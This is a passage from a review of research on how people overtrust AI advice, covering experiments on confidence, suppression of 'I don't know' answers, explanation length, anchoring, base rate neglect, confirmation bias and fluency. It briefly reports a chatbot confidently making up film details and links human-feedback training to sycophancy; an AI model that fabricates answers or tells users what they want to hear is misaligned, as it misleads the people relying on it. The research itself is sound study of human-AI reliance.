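The dermatologists also knew the AI's accuracy, while the clinicians did not. The dermatologists saw a number on a scale, whereas the clinicians read a diagnosis and a recommendation in words, which may be more persuasive or just harder to check. The clinicians had to accept or reject the whole recommendation, while the dermatologists could move part of the way towards the AI's rating. No experiment described here varied any of these features while keeping the professionals and the cases the same. A simple start would be to give one group of nurses the clinicians' 21 cases with a first answer and another group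 the same cases without one.

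## What does AI advice do to people's confidence?

Overtrust is a belief, so the most direct way to detect it is to ask people how sure they are rather than count the answers they accept. A nurse may follow a recommendation she doubts because she has nothing better to go on, and a chatbot's agreement may make a student much surer of an answer he would have given anyway.

Most researchers ask participants how sure they are of their own final answer rather than how likely the AI's answer is to be right. The two questions are nearly equivalent when a participant has adopted the AI's answer, but when the participant has rejected it, confidence in the final answer reveals little about trust in the AI. Other researchers ask participants how well they did on a whole test, and the responses reflect both trust in the AI and participants' opinions of their own ability.

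### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied suspension of judgement, which means declining to answer because one does not know enough. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. Some also had access to an AI system that used the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online because they expected the model to make up answers, and its answers were nearly always wrong.

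In Study 1a, people without the AI suspended judgement on 36 per cent of the questions, and people with it did so on 6 per cent. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b the researchers repeated the experiment with three stored answers for each question, showing one at random to anyone who asked. This time, people suspended judgement on 44 per cent of the questions without the AI and 3 per cent with it.

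Participants in these two experiments lost nothing for wrong answers, so they had no reason not to guess. In Study 2, half of the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Among participants without payoffs, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Extra guessing cannot explain that fall, because the percentage is out of all six questions, so attempting more of them cannot lower it. Some people must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone.

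| Study | Payoffs | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live AI) | None | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b (stored answers) | None | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | None | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | ±10 cents | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 (payoff reminders) | None | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 (payoff reminders) | ±10 cents | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
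| 4 (AI answer always shown) | None | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | ±10 cents | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In Study 3, the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs at every question and removed the confidence ratings, since those ratings might have encouraged guessing. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside each question whether or not participants wanted it, as AI summaries do above search results. Participants suspended judgement about as rarely as when they could choose whether to see the answer.

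Payoffs led people to consult the AI less often, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. They also raised the accuracy of people with access to the AI by five to seven percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that payoffs would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction about AI failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 3, payoffs raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by nine percentage points without the AI and by six with it, a difference well within chance. The proportional increase was larger for people with the AI, whose rate more than quadrupled from a very low base. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so.

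Under the ten-cent rule, answering pays on average only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Participants with the AI and payoffs in Study 2 answered almost every question, were right 17 per cent of the time and lost about 6.4 cents per question under the rule, compared with 1.2 cents for those without the AI. Yet their average confidence was 73.5. If that number is read as a probability, they expected to gain about 4.7 cents per question, so answering made sense. Their mistake was believing that their answers were likely to be right, which makes this a clearer case of overtrust than most experiments that count only accepted answers.

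### What the participants could have known

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that when participants said "I don't know" less often, they cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that the AI was unreliable, since nobody had told them and a plausible answer about an obscure film contains few clues that it is false.

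Anyone used to the leading chatbots had reason to expect a good answer. In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's vehicle but did well on most of the rest. Of the 18 replies that the researchers reproduce, 13 (72 per cent) fit the study's list of acceptable answers, so an average confidence of 76 would have been about right for someone using one of those models. Eighteen replies are too few for the close match to mean much, but participants may have applied a fair estimate of chatbots in general to an unusually bad one. If so, their trust lacked specificity, in Lee and See's sense, but they did not have exaggerated faith in AI as a whole.

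Participants who had the AI and no payoffs also seem to have copied its stored replies almost every time. Two of the 18 replies, a green turtle and a white football kit, match acceptable answers, so a person who always copied the AI would have scored about 11 per cent. These participants scored 10, 11 and 7 per cent in the last three experiments. The researchers did not report how often people adopted the AI's answer, so the rate of copying can only be inferred from the scores.

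The experiments are therefore good evidence that people rarely admit ignorance when a plausible answer is available, and that they do not detect made-up details. They do not measure how often AI misleads people in everyday use, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not intend them to. Nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the AI is usually right. If it does, the reduction may be an improvement, because people with a reliable answer have less reason to say "I don't know". People who have money at stake and learn that the AI is right only one time in ten should go back to admitting ignorance. If they did not, that would be stronger evidence of bias.

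### Does confidence rise more than accuracy?

Psychologists usually measure overconfidence by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from average confidence. This treats a rating on a 0–100 scale as a probability, which participants may not intend, but it lets researchers compare different experiments.

In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 and people without one at 65.3, although about half of the chatbot's answers were faulty. Participants who happened to get more faulty answers were not detectably less confident. People without a chatbot were already overconfident by about 20 points. The chatbot also raised accuracy by about five points overall, so it added only about six points of overconfidence. In the third experiment, it added about one point.

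*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports a similar result for 342 Chinese undergraduates. The students answered 24 questions about logic, data and the credibility of sources, and rated their confidence in each answer. A third then consulted ChatGPT, which was right on about two thirds of the questions, before giving a final answer. Another third did the same but also answered three questions about their reasons before deciding, and the rest worked alone. Students who consulted ChatGPT without the extra questions finished 7.7 points more confident and 6.6 points more accurate than those who worked alone.

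| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Overconfidence without AI | Overconfidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no payoffs | About 1 in 9 | 2 points | 66 points |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | 20 points | 26 points |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | About half | 25 points | 26 points |
| Ren, ChatGPT without extra questions | About two thirds | 3 points | 4 points |

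AI advice made people more confident in every row of the table, but it made them much more overconfident only where the AI was nearly always wrong. The tasks and scales differ too much to support a firm rule, but we would expect this pattern if people have a fairly fixed level of confidence in an AI's answers and their overconfidence depends on how often the experimenter makes those answers wrong.

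People's confidence hardly depends on whether a particular answer is right, a more serious problem that averages hide. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence at roughly 82 out of 100 whether the chatbot was accurate or faulty. They got 74 per cent of the questions right with an accurate chatbot and 38 per cent with a faulty one, so they were overconfident by about eight points with the accurate chatbot and 44 with the faulty one. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22 per cent better odds of being correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw advice without an explanation rated their confidence at 5.86 out of seven when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong.

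AI advice does not always raise confidence. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about short online videos. Some could only watch the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to them. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with or without the assistant, which left little room for it to rise. For some participants, the assistant gave good answers for two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning. Among those who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20 per cent, but confidence did not change.

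After two rounds of good answers, these participants reasonably expected a third and stayed confident. But they could have checked the evidence with one click, and it would have corrected them. Participants who had watched the relevant part before getting false answers were only five to nine points less accurate than people who had no assistant.

### Why longer answers convince

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured overtrust more directly by asking people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Participants saw a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, but not the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional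 subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally thought the models' answers were more reliable than they were, which they call the calibration gap. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they call the discrimination gap. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Little of the information the models contained about their own likely errors reached the participants.

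Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were unsure about an unusually large share of them and got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Participants who knew roughly how well these models usually performed would have overestimated them here. But the choice of questions does not explain why people could barely tell good answers from bad. These models were also much weaker than the ones people use now.

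A second set of experiments varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while bare answers gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in long ones. The extra words did not help them judge, as they rated the right answer above the wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare answers.

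The length of an explanation may be a reasonable clue to a human adviser's knowledge, because someone who can explain a subject in detail often knows it, but a language model can write fluently at length in support of almost anything. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Once a model has given an answer, it may also generate whatever text best fits that answer, right or wrong.

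Other experiments separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent and left their confidence unchanged. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81, without improving their accuracy. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), which tested AI advice in several rhetorical styles, reports that confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve accuracy.

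People respond to expressions of doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were much less confident in answers worded "I am not sure" than in answers worded "I am somewhat sure". The researchers used their data to simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence, and found that both gaps narrowed. But people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but knew too little to replace it. Being able to decline to answer, as in the film experiments, or to look the answer up might have helped them.

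### Do people notice the AI's influence?

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants predicted they would use AI on 33 per cent of a set of tasks, while the actual rate was 47 per cent. On the easy versions, they predicted 20 per cent and the actual rate was 38 per cent. People who misjudge how often they use AI may also misjudge how much it shapes their answers, which would make its influence harder to correct for, but these figures don't measure that.

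After each question, students who had used ChatGPT rated how much it had influenced them. Ren compared these ratings with how often the students' final answers matched ChatGPT's recommendations. Ren concludes that students in the group without extra questions relied on ChatGPT more than they realised, but the data do not support this.

Ren compared a seven-point rating with a percentage by converting both to standard scores, which express how far each student was from the average of all students with ChatGPT. Each measure therefore averages zero across those students, so the scores can show that one group underestimates its reliance compared with another, but not that students in general underestimate theirs. The difference between the two measures must also average zero across the two groups, which were equal in size, but the reported group averages, −0.22 and −0.02, are both negative.

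Another figure is hard to accept. Ren reports that in the group without extra questions, 59 per cent of final answers matched ChatGPT's. But these students accepted 62.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations and got 72.4 per cent of all questions right, which is possible only if they agreed with ChatGPT on about 80 per cent of the questions.

The measure also counts an answer that matches ChatGPT's as reliance even when the student had already chosen it. The students were at least partly aware of ChatGPT's influence, which they rated at 5.2 out of 7 on average. A sounder test would use the first answers Ren collected to check whether students who changed an answer after consulting ChatGPT knew that it was the reason.

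### Borrowed confidence and ordinary overconfidence

Overconfidence existed long before chatbots. Psychologists measure it by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy on each question, or by asking them to estimate their total score or rank themselves against others. Most people rate themselves as better than average. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who perform badly overestimate their scores while people who perform well underestimate theirs, although some researchers think the pattern is partly a statistical artefact.

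Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group from an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. The Dunning–Kruger pattern, which was clear in the comparison group, disappeared. A second study, with 452 people who were paid for judging their own scores accurately, had similar results. One explanation is that participants based their estimates on how good ChatGPT seemed, and it seemed equally good to strong and weak reasoners.

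This suggests that overconfidence taken from an AI differs from the ordinary kind. Someone who wrongly remembers that Sydney is the capital of Australia is sure because the answer comes easily to mind. Someone who reads it in a chatbot's reply may have no memory of the matter, and is sure only because the chatbot seems reliable. A geography test would reveal the faulty memory, but finding the misplaced trust would require checking the chatbot's answers. Errors taken from an AI may also be more alike, because everyone who consults the same system may become confident of the same mistake, whereas people's memories fail in different places.

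People who overrate their own ability have less reason to take advice, whereas people who overrate an AI take too much of it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a tutorial corrected people who had underrated their own performance. Their self-assessments improved, but they then relied on the AI less appropriately and did worse. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done may have given them the illusion that they were better than the AI. Making people's self-confidence more accurate therefore does not necessarily cure overtrust or improve their use of advice.

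The confidence people gain from AI advice would be more worrying if they mistook it for knowledge of their own. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their findings with earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Their experiments do not test for this mistake, because the researchers asked people how sure they were of an answer, not how much they knew about the film. A participant could be 76 per cent sure that the turtle is grey while knowing that the information came from the AI.

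The evidence on what happens to people's confidence once the AI is gone is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed. Feedback during the task weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. By contrast, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that 704 people who had practised with or without AI underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had practised without AI guessed too low by 0.9 questions on average, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5, but the differences between the groups were within chance. If practising with AI had convinced people that they had mastered what only the AI could do, they should have overestimated their scores.

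## Is overtrust a version of anchoring, base rate neglect or another known bias?

People who are too sure of an AI answer have given one piece of evidence too much weight. Psychologists described several errors of this kind long before chatbots, and four might explain overtrust: anchoring, base rate neglect, confirmation bias, and the tendency to believe statements that are familiar or easy to read. Each would lead people to accept AI advice under different conditions, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

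### Anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described how people estimate a number by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. According to the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65.

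The usual measure, the anchoring index, divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. Here it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of zero would mean the wheel had no influence, and an index of one would mean the estimates moved as far as the wheel did. Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts research by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice and then were biased towards the result when they chose a criminal sentence.

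Any movement towards the numbers from the wheel or the dice was an error, because those numbers contained no information about the answer. AI advice usually contains some, so moving towards it can be sensible. Therefore, although the weight of advice closely resembles the anchoring index, it cannot show by itself that people are anchored.

This problem affects *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' second estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence was slightly greater under time pressure. In about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, experts moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong one after seeing an incorrect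 AI estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's influence on pathologists as anchoring. But they also note that people in other research moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, although giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. By that standard, the pathologists used the AI's advice about as much as they should have. Their accuracy also improved overall.

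An expert who ignored the AI could also have seemed to follow it. One of the study's two measures counts any change in the expert's estimate, whether toward the AI's figure or away from it. If an expert first says 40 per cent, the AI says 60 and the expert then says 30, this measure gives the AI a weight of 0.25, although the expert moved away from its figure. The other measure, a regression, avoids this problem but can still make the AI seem influential when it wasn't. The AI's figure and a fresh look at the image both reflect the true percentage, so the AI's figure would help predict an expert's second estimate even if the expert had never seen that figure. The experiment had no control group that made both estimates without AI.

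Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave an early mathematical account of anchoring on AI. They consider a yes-or-no question and start from Bayes' rule, which states how far evidence should change a belief:

odds of yes = (case evidence)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

The first two terms are ratios of how likely the evidence would be if the answer were yes to how likely it would be if the answer were no. The prior odds represent what the person believed before seeing the evidence. All three exponents equal one for an ideal reasoner. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring on the AI as β above one and confirmation bias as γ above one.

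Suppose an AI system is right 80 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct, so it is four times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. A person with no other information should be 80 per cent sure of a "yes". If β is 1.5, the ratio of four becomes eight, and the person is 89 per cent sure. But someone who weighs evidence perfectly and wrongly thinks the AI is 89 per cent accurate would reach the same belief. A β above one therefore describes overtrust but doesn't identify which of these errors caused it.

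To test whether more time reduces anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's predictions to help them. They told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. This was true in the practice round, but only 58 per cent of its predictions in the main test were correct. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction where they expected trained participants to notice the error. Participants disagreed with these predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

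This result fits anchoring, since adjusting away from a starting value takes time. It fits almost any other account equally well, because people with more time can also examine the student's record more thoroughly. Participants had been told to expect 85 per cent accuracy, so giving the AI a lot of weight was reasonable. Rastogi and colleagues also cite a theory that treats insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between accuracy and time.

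Researchers also disagree about what the anchor is. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that it can be the AI's suggestion, the user's own first estimate or an early impression of the AI's accuracy. Anchoring can therefore explain both a user who moves towards the AI's suggestion and one who keeps their first estimate, so it predicts neither result unless researchers specify the anchor in advance.

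A decisive test for anchoring would use AI numbers that people know to be worthless. If a chatbot said that a small town had 40 million people, or that it had picked the figure at random, people using advice sensibly would ignore the number, while anchored people would still raise their estimates. None of the experiments described here included such numbers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which reviews research on advice, states that people often discount advice far from their first judgement, but it also cites clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement.

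Anchoring is also a poor fit for answers that are not numbers, because a person can't move 36 per cent of the way from "I don't know" to "a grey turtle". In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people seem to have copied the AI's answers whole.

### Base rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard medical example of breast screening. Suppose 1 per cent of women screened have cancer, and a mammogram flags 80 per cent of those who do and 10 per cent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, the test flags eight of the ten with cancer and 99 of the 990 without, so only about 7 per cent of the women it flags have cancer.

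Researchers measure base rate neglect by comparing people's estimates with this figure. Many people, including physicians, give an answer near 80 per cent. They have confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that overreliance on AI is often the same mistake. In their account, a person wants to know whether some hypothesis *H* is true, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, and the AI's output is a piece of evidence *E*. Two properties of the system determine how strong that evidence is. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule then becomes

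p(*H* | *E*) = recall × p(*H*) ÷ [recall × p(*H*) + FPR × p(not *H*)].

Take a fraud detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, in a setting where 5 per cent of transactions are fraudulent. The probability that a flagged transaction is fraudulent is

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.140, or about 32 per cent.

Out of 1,000 transactions, 50 are fraudulent and the system flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones, so 45 of its 140 flags are right.

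Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two possible errors. A person may assume at the start that fraud and honesty are equally likely, or may treat recall as the final probability. Both errors lead to a belief of 90 per cent here, which is 58 percentage points too high. But if the false positive rate were 20 per cent, someone who starts from even odds would be 82 per cent sure, while someone who relies on recall would still be 90 per cent sure.

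The system in this example is right about 90 per cent of all transactions, so a user could know its overall accuracy exactly and still greatly overtrust its flags. The same user would slightly undertrust its decisions to clear transactions, which are right 99.4 per cent of the time. Base rate neglect therefore does not always lead to overtrust. If 95 per cent of transactions warranted a flag instead of 5 per cent, a flag would be right 99.4 per cent of the time, and a user who ignored the base rate and assumed 90 per cent would trust it too little.

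As with the decision to check an answer, an overestimate does harm only if it changes what someone does. A 32 per cent chance of fraud may be enough reason to phone the customer, but not to block the account without asking first.

### Where the Bayesian account works and where it strains

The proposal suits systems that sort cases into a few known categories, where someone has measured the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate. Researchers can also use it to identify a mistake without knowing whether the particular verdict was right. But Mikhaylova and colleagues offer it as a theory. They designed a prototype screen to show users how their own prior probability combines with the AI's error rates, but they have not tested the screen or shown experimentally that base rate neglect causes overreliance.

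The formula is of little use for open-ended answers. Suppose *H* is "this answer about my lease is correct" and *E* is "the chatbot gave an answer". A chatbot gives an answer whether or not the answer is correct, so recall and the false positive rate are both 100 per cent. The formula then returns the probability it started with, which is the share of such answers that are correct, or the chatbot's reliability. Saying that the user neglected this base rate only restates that the user overtrusts the chatbot.

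The comparison also changes the meaning of base rate neglect. In the classic tasks, people pay too much attention to the particular case and too little to general statistics. Mikhaylova and colleagues also apply the term to people who ignore clues about the case that the AI could not see. Skitka's students, who followed their aid without looking at their gauges, would fit this usage, although a gauge reading is evidence about the case and not a base rate. The students also failed to look for information, whereas people in the classic tasks are given the base rate and do not use it.

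The experiment by von Felten and colleagues comes closest to a test. They gave 46 people in Britain lists of nonspecific symptoms and asked whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described the cold as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Before they saw advice from an AI trained on balanced data, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants did not neglect the base rate of dengue, since they chose it less often than a cold. But the symptoms fit all three diseases, so anyone who took the instructions seriously should hardly ever have chosen dengue.

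Participants also used an AI trained mostly on dengue cases. Its advice doubled their odds of choosing dengue compared with the balanced AI's advice. Over repeated rounds, they began to choose dengue more often even before they saw the advice. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the skewed AI amplified base rate neglect, though they accept that anchoring may explain part of the pattern. Participants may also have inferred that dengue was common among these patients because the AI diagnosed it so often. In that case, they revised their estimate of the base rate using bad evidence rather than ignoring the base rate.

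The same people were reluctant to follow the skewed AI. When it was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced AI. Someone who remembered that dengue was very rare would have done the same. The researchers counted this as a failure because they had built their artificial cases without regard to how common the diseases are.

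A larger experiment is evidence against the idea that people usually give AI evidence too much weight and their prior beliefs too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Kovach and colleagues fitted an equation much like that of Rastogi and colleagues to more than 60,000 pairs of estimates. The exponent was 0.78 for prior beliefs and 0.51 for the AI's recommendation, which means that participants gave both too little weight, especially the AI's recommendation.

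Participants also underestimated the AI. It judged 76 per cent of the photographs correctly, but they put its accuracy at 67 or 68 per cent on average, even when the researchers had told them the true figure. Their own accuracy rose from 62 per cent before the advice to 66 per cent after it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions. The radiologists also wrongly treated their own reading and the AI's as independent, although both came from the same image.

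These results do not rule out base rate neglect in other settings. The prior in the photograph experiment was each person's own impression of a face, which people may trust more than they would trust a printed statistic. Kovach and colleagues also found that other equations fitted their data better, so the exponents are a rough summary. Still, these participants underweighted the AI evidence, which counts against the view that people always overweight it.

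### Confirmation bias

In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and test only sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Each set also fits the real rule, which is any three increasing numbers, so they confidently announce the wrong rule. Researchers measure how often people announce a wrong rule, or how rarely they try a set that could prove their guess wrong.

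Psychologists also use "confirmation bias" for giving more credit to evidence that agrees with an existing belief. This bias would lead people to accept an AI's advice more readily when it matches their own view. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis.

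But agreement is a good reason for trust. Suppose a person is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an AI system about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 56 per cent of questions and both wrong on 6 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right about 63 per cent of the time. An ideal reasoner would therefore be about 27 percentage points more confident in the AI's answer when it matched the person's. Only a larger gap would indicate bias, and the description of the mental-health experiment does not include a comparison with the ideal gap.

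The calculation assumes that the chatbot's answer is independent of the user's, which is often not the case. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) links training on human feedback to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the extreme case, a chatbot repeats whatever the user already thinks, and the shared answer is right only 70 per cent of the time. A user who treats the chatbot as an independent opinion will be 90 per cent sure, which is 20 points of overtrust. The user's inference is reasonable, but it relies on a false assumption about why the chatbot agreed.

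The photograph experiment contradicts a simple version of confirmation bias. If people resist evidence against their beliefs, those with the strongest beliefs should change their estimates least, but they changed them most. Participants who thought there was at most a 10 per cent chance that someone was over 21 raised their estimate from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent, on average, when the AI disagreed. Using the AI's actual error rates and assuming independent errors, Bayes' rule gives only about 7 per cent. Participants who began between 40 and 50 per cent moved about eight points when the AI disagreed, although the same calculation implies about 24.

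People thus overreacted when they were sure and underreacted when they were unsure. One possible reason is that they overstated their initial certainty. Someone who says 2.5 per cent after a four-second look at a stranger's face may not mean it, and may sensibly back down when the AI disagrees. People also have little personal stake in a stranger's age, and may defend a diagnosis or a political opinion much harder.

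*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed disagreements between participants and persuaders, most of which were language models. Each additional ten points of initial confidence lowered the odds that a participant would be persuaded by about 18 per cent. But confident participants were also better at telling good arguments from bad ones. When participants were 90 per cent confident, persuaders succeeded about 17 percentage points more often if they argued for the truth, compared with about one point more often when participants were 50 per cent confident. People who know something about a subject could be expected to resist false claims more than true ones, but general resistance to opposing views would not produce that difference.

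Counting how often people agree with an AI's wrong answers can also make overtrust look more common than it is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2 per cent of a language model's wrong answers but only 67.2 per cent of its correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so many participants would have given a wrong answer without the model, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

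Confirmation bias cannot explain why people accept an AI's answers on subjects about which they have no opinion, because they have no belief to confirm. At most, it could explain why users find it so hard to give up a wrong answer that matches their own guess.

### Fluency and repetition

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate how true plausible statements seemed, in several sessions some weeks apart. Repeated statements came to seem truer than new ones, whether or not they were true. Reber and Schwarz later found that people were also more likely to believe statements printed in easy-to-read colours. Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency" and measure its effect as the difference in belief between repeated and new statements, or between easy and hard presentations of the same statement.

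Fluency can be a useful clue to truth when the two go together. If most of what people read is accurate, for example, the statements they see often, and so find easy to process, will mostly be accurate. A chatbot weakens that connection because it writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones. Suppose 80 per cent of its answers are correct, and 95 per cent of the correct answers and 85 per cent of the wrong ones sound convincing. A convincing answer then has about an 82 per cent chance of being correct, only two percentage points higher than the average answer. A user who takes fluency as strong evidence will therefore be much too confident.

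If fluency causes overtrust, changing the wording of an answer should change how much people believe it, even when its accuracy stays the same. Several experiments support this. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right from wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) fixed an AI's accuracy at 50 per cent and paid participants for each correct judgement. Participants still judged more of its answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. They were misled least often when they saw arguments both for and against the answer.

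Wording clearly matters, but ease of reading may not be the reason. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that messages from language models were more persuasive than those from people, even though they were longer, more complex and used harder vocabulary. If ease of reading explained the difference, the human messages should have been more persuasive. The researchers point to a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume a confident speaker is knowledgeable. Explanations also contain arguments, which may convince a person whatever their style.

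Other studies show that people miss errors in polished text, but they don't establish that the polish is the cause. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 people gave fluent false statements an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test the same false statements in clumsier prose, so we can't tell whether the fluency misled people or they just didn't know the facts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so this shift could have several causes.

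Research on repetition is the older half of this literature, but none of these experiments tests repetition with AI. Researchers could do so by showing people one wrong chatbot answer in three sessions and another only once, then comparing how much they believe each. The result could matter in practice because a user who asks a chatbot the same question twice may take the second reply as independent support for the first.

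### What would tell the explanations apart?

Any of the four biases could lead people to accept wrong answers, so counting how often they do cannot show which bias caused it. Researchers have to vary something that should change the acceptance rate under one explanation but not under the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | People move part of the way towards AI numbers they know to be absurd or random | People move towards informative AI estimates; the distinctive case is untested |
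| Base rate neglect | People trust flags too much when the condition is rare and too little when it is common | People partly ignored stated base rates, but elsewhere they underweighted AI more than their own beliefs |
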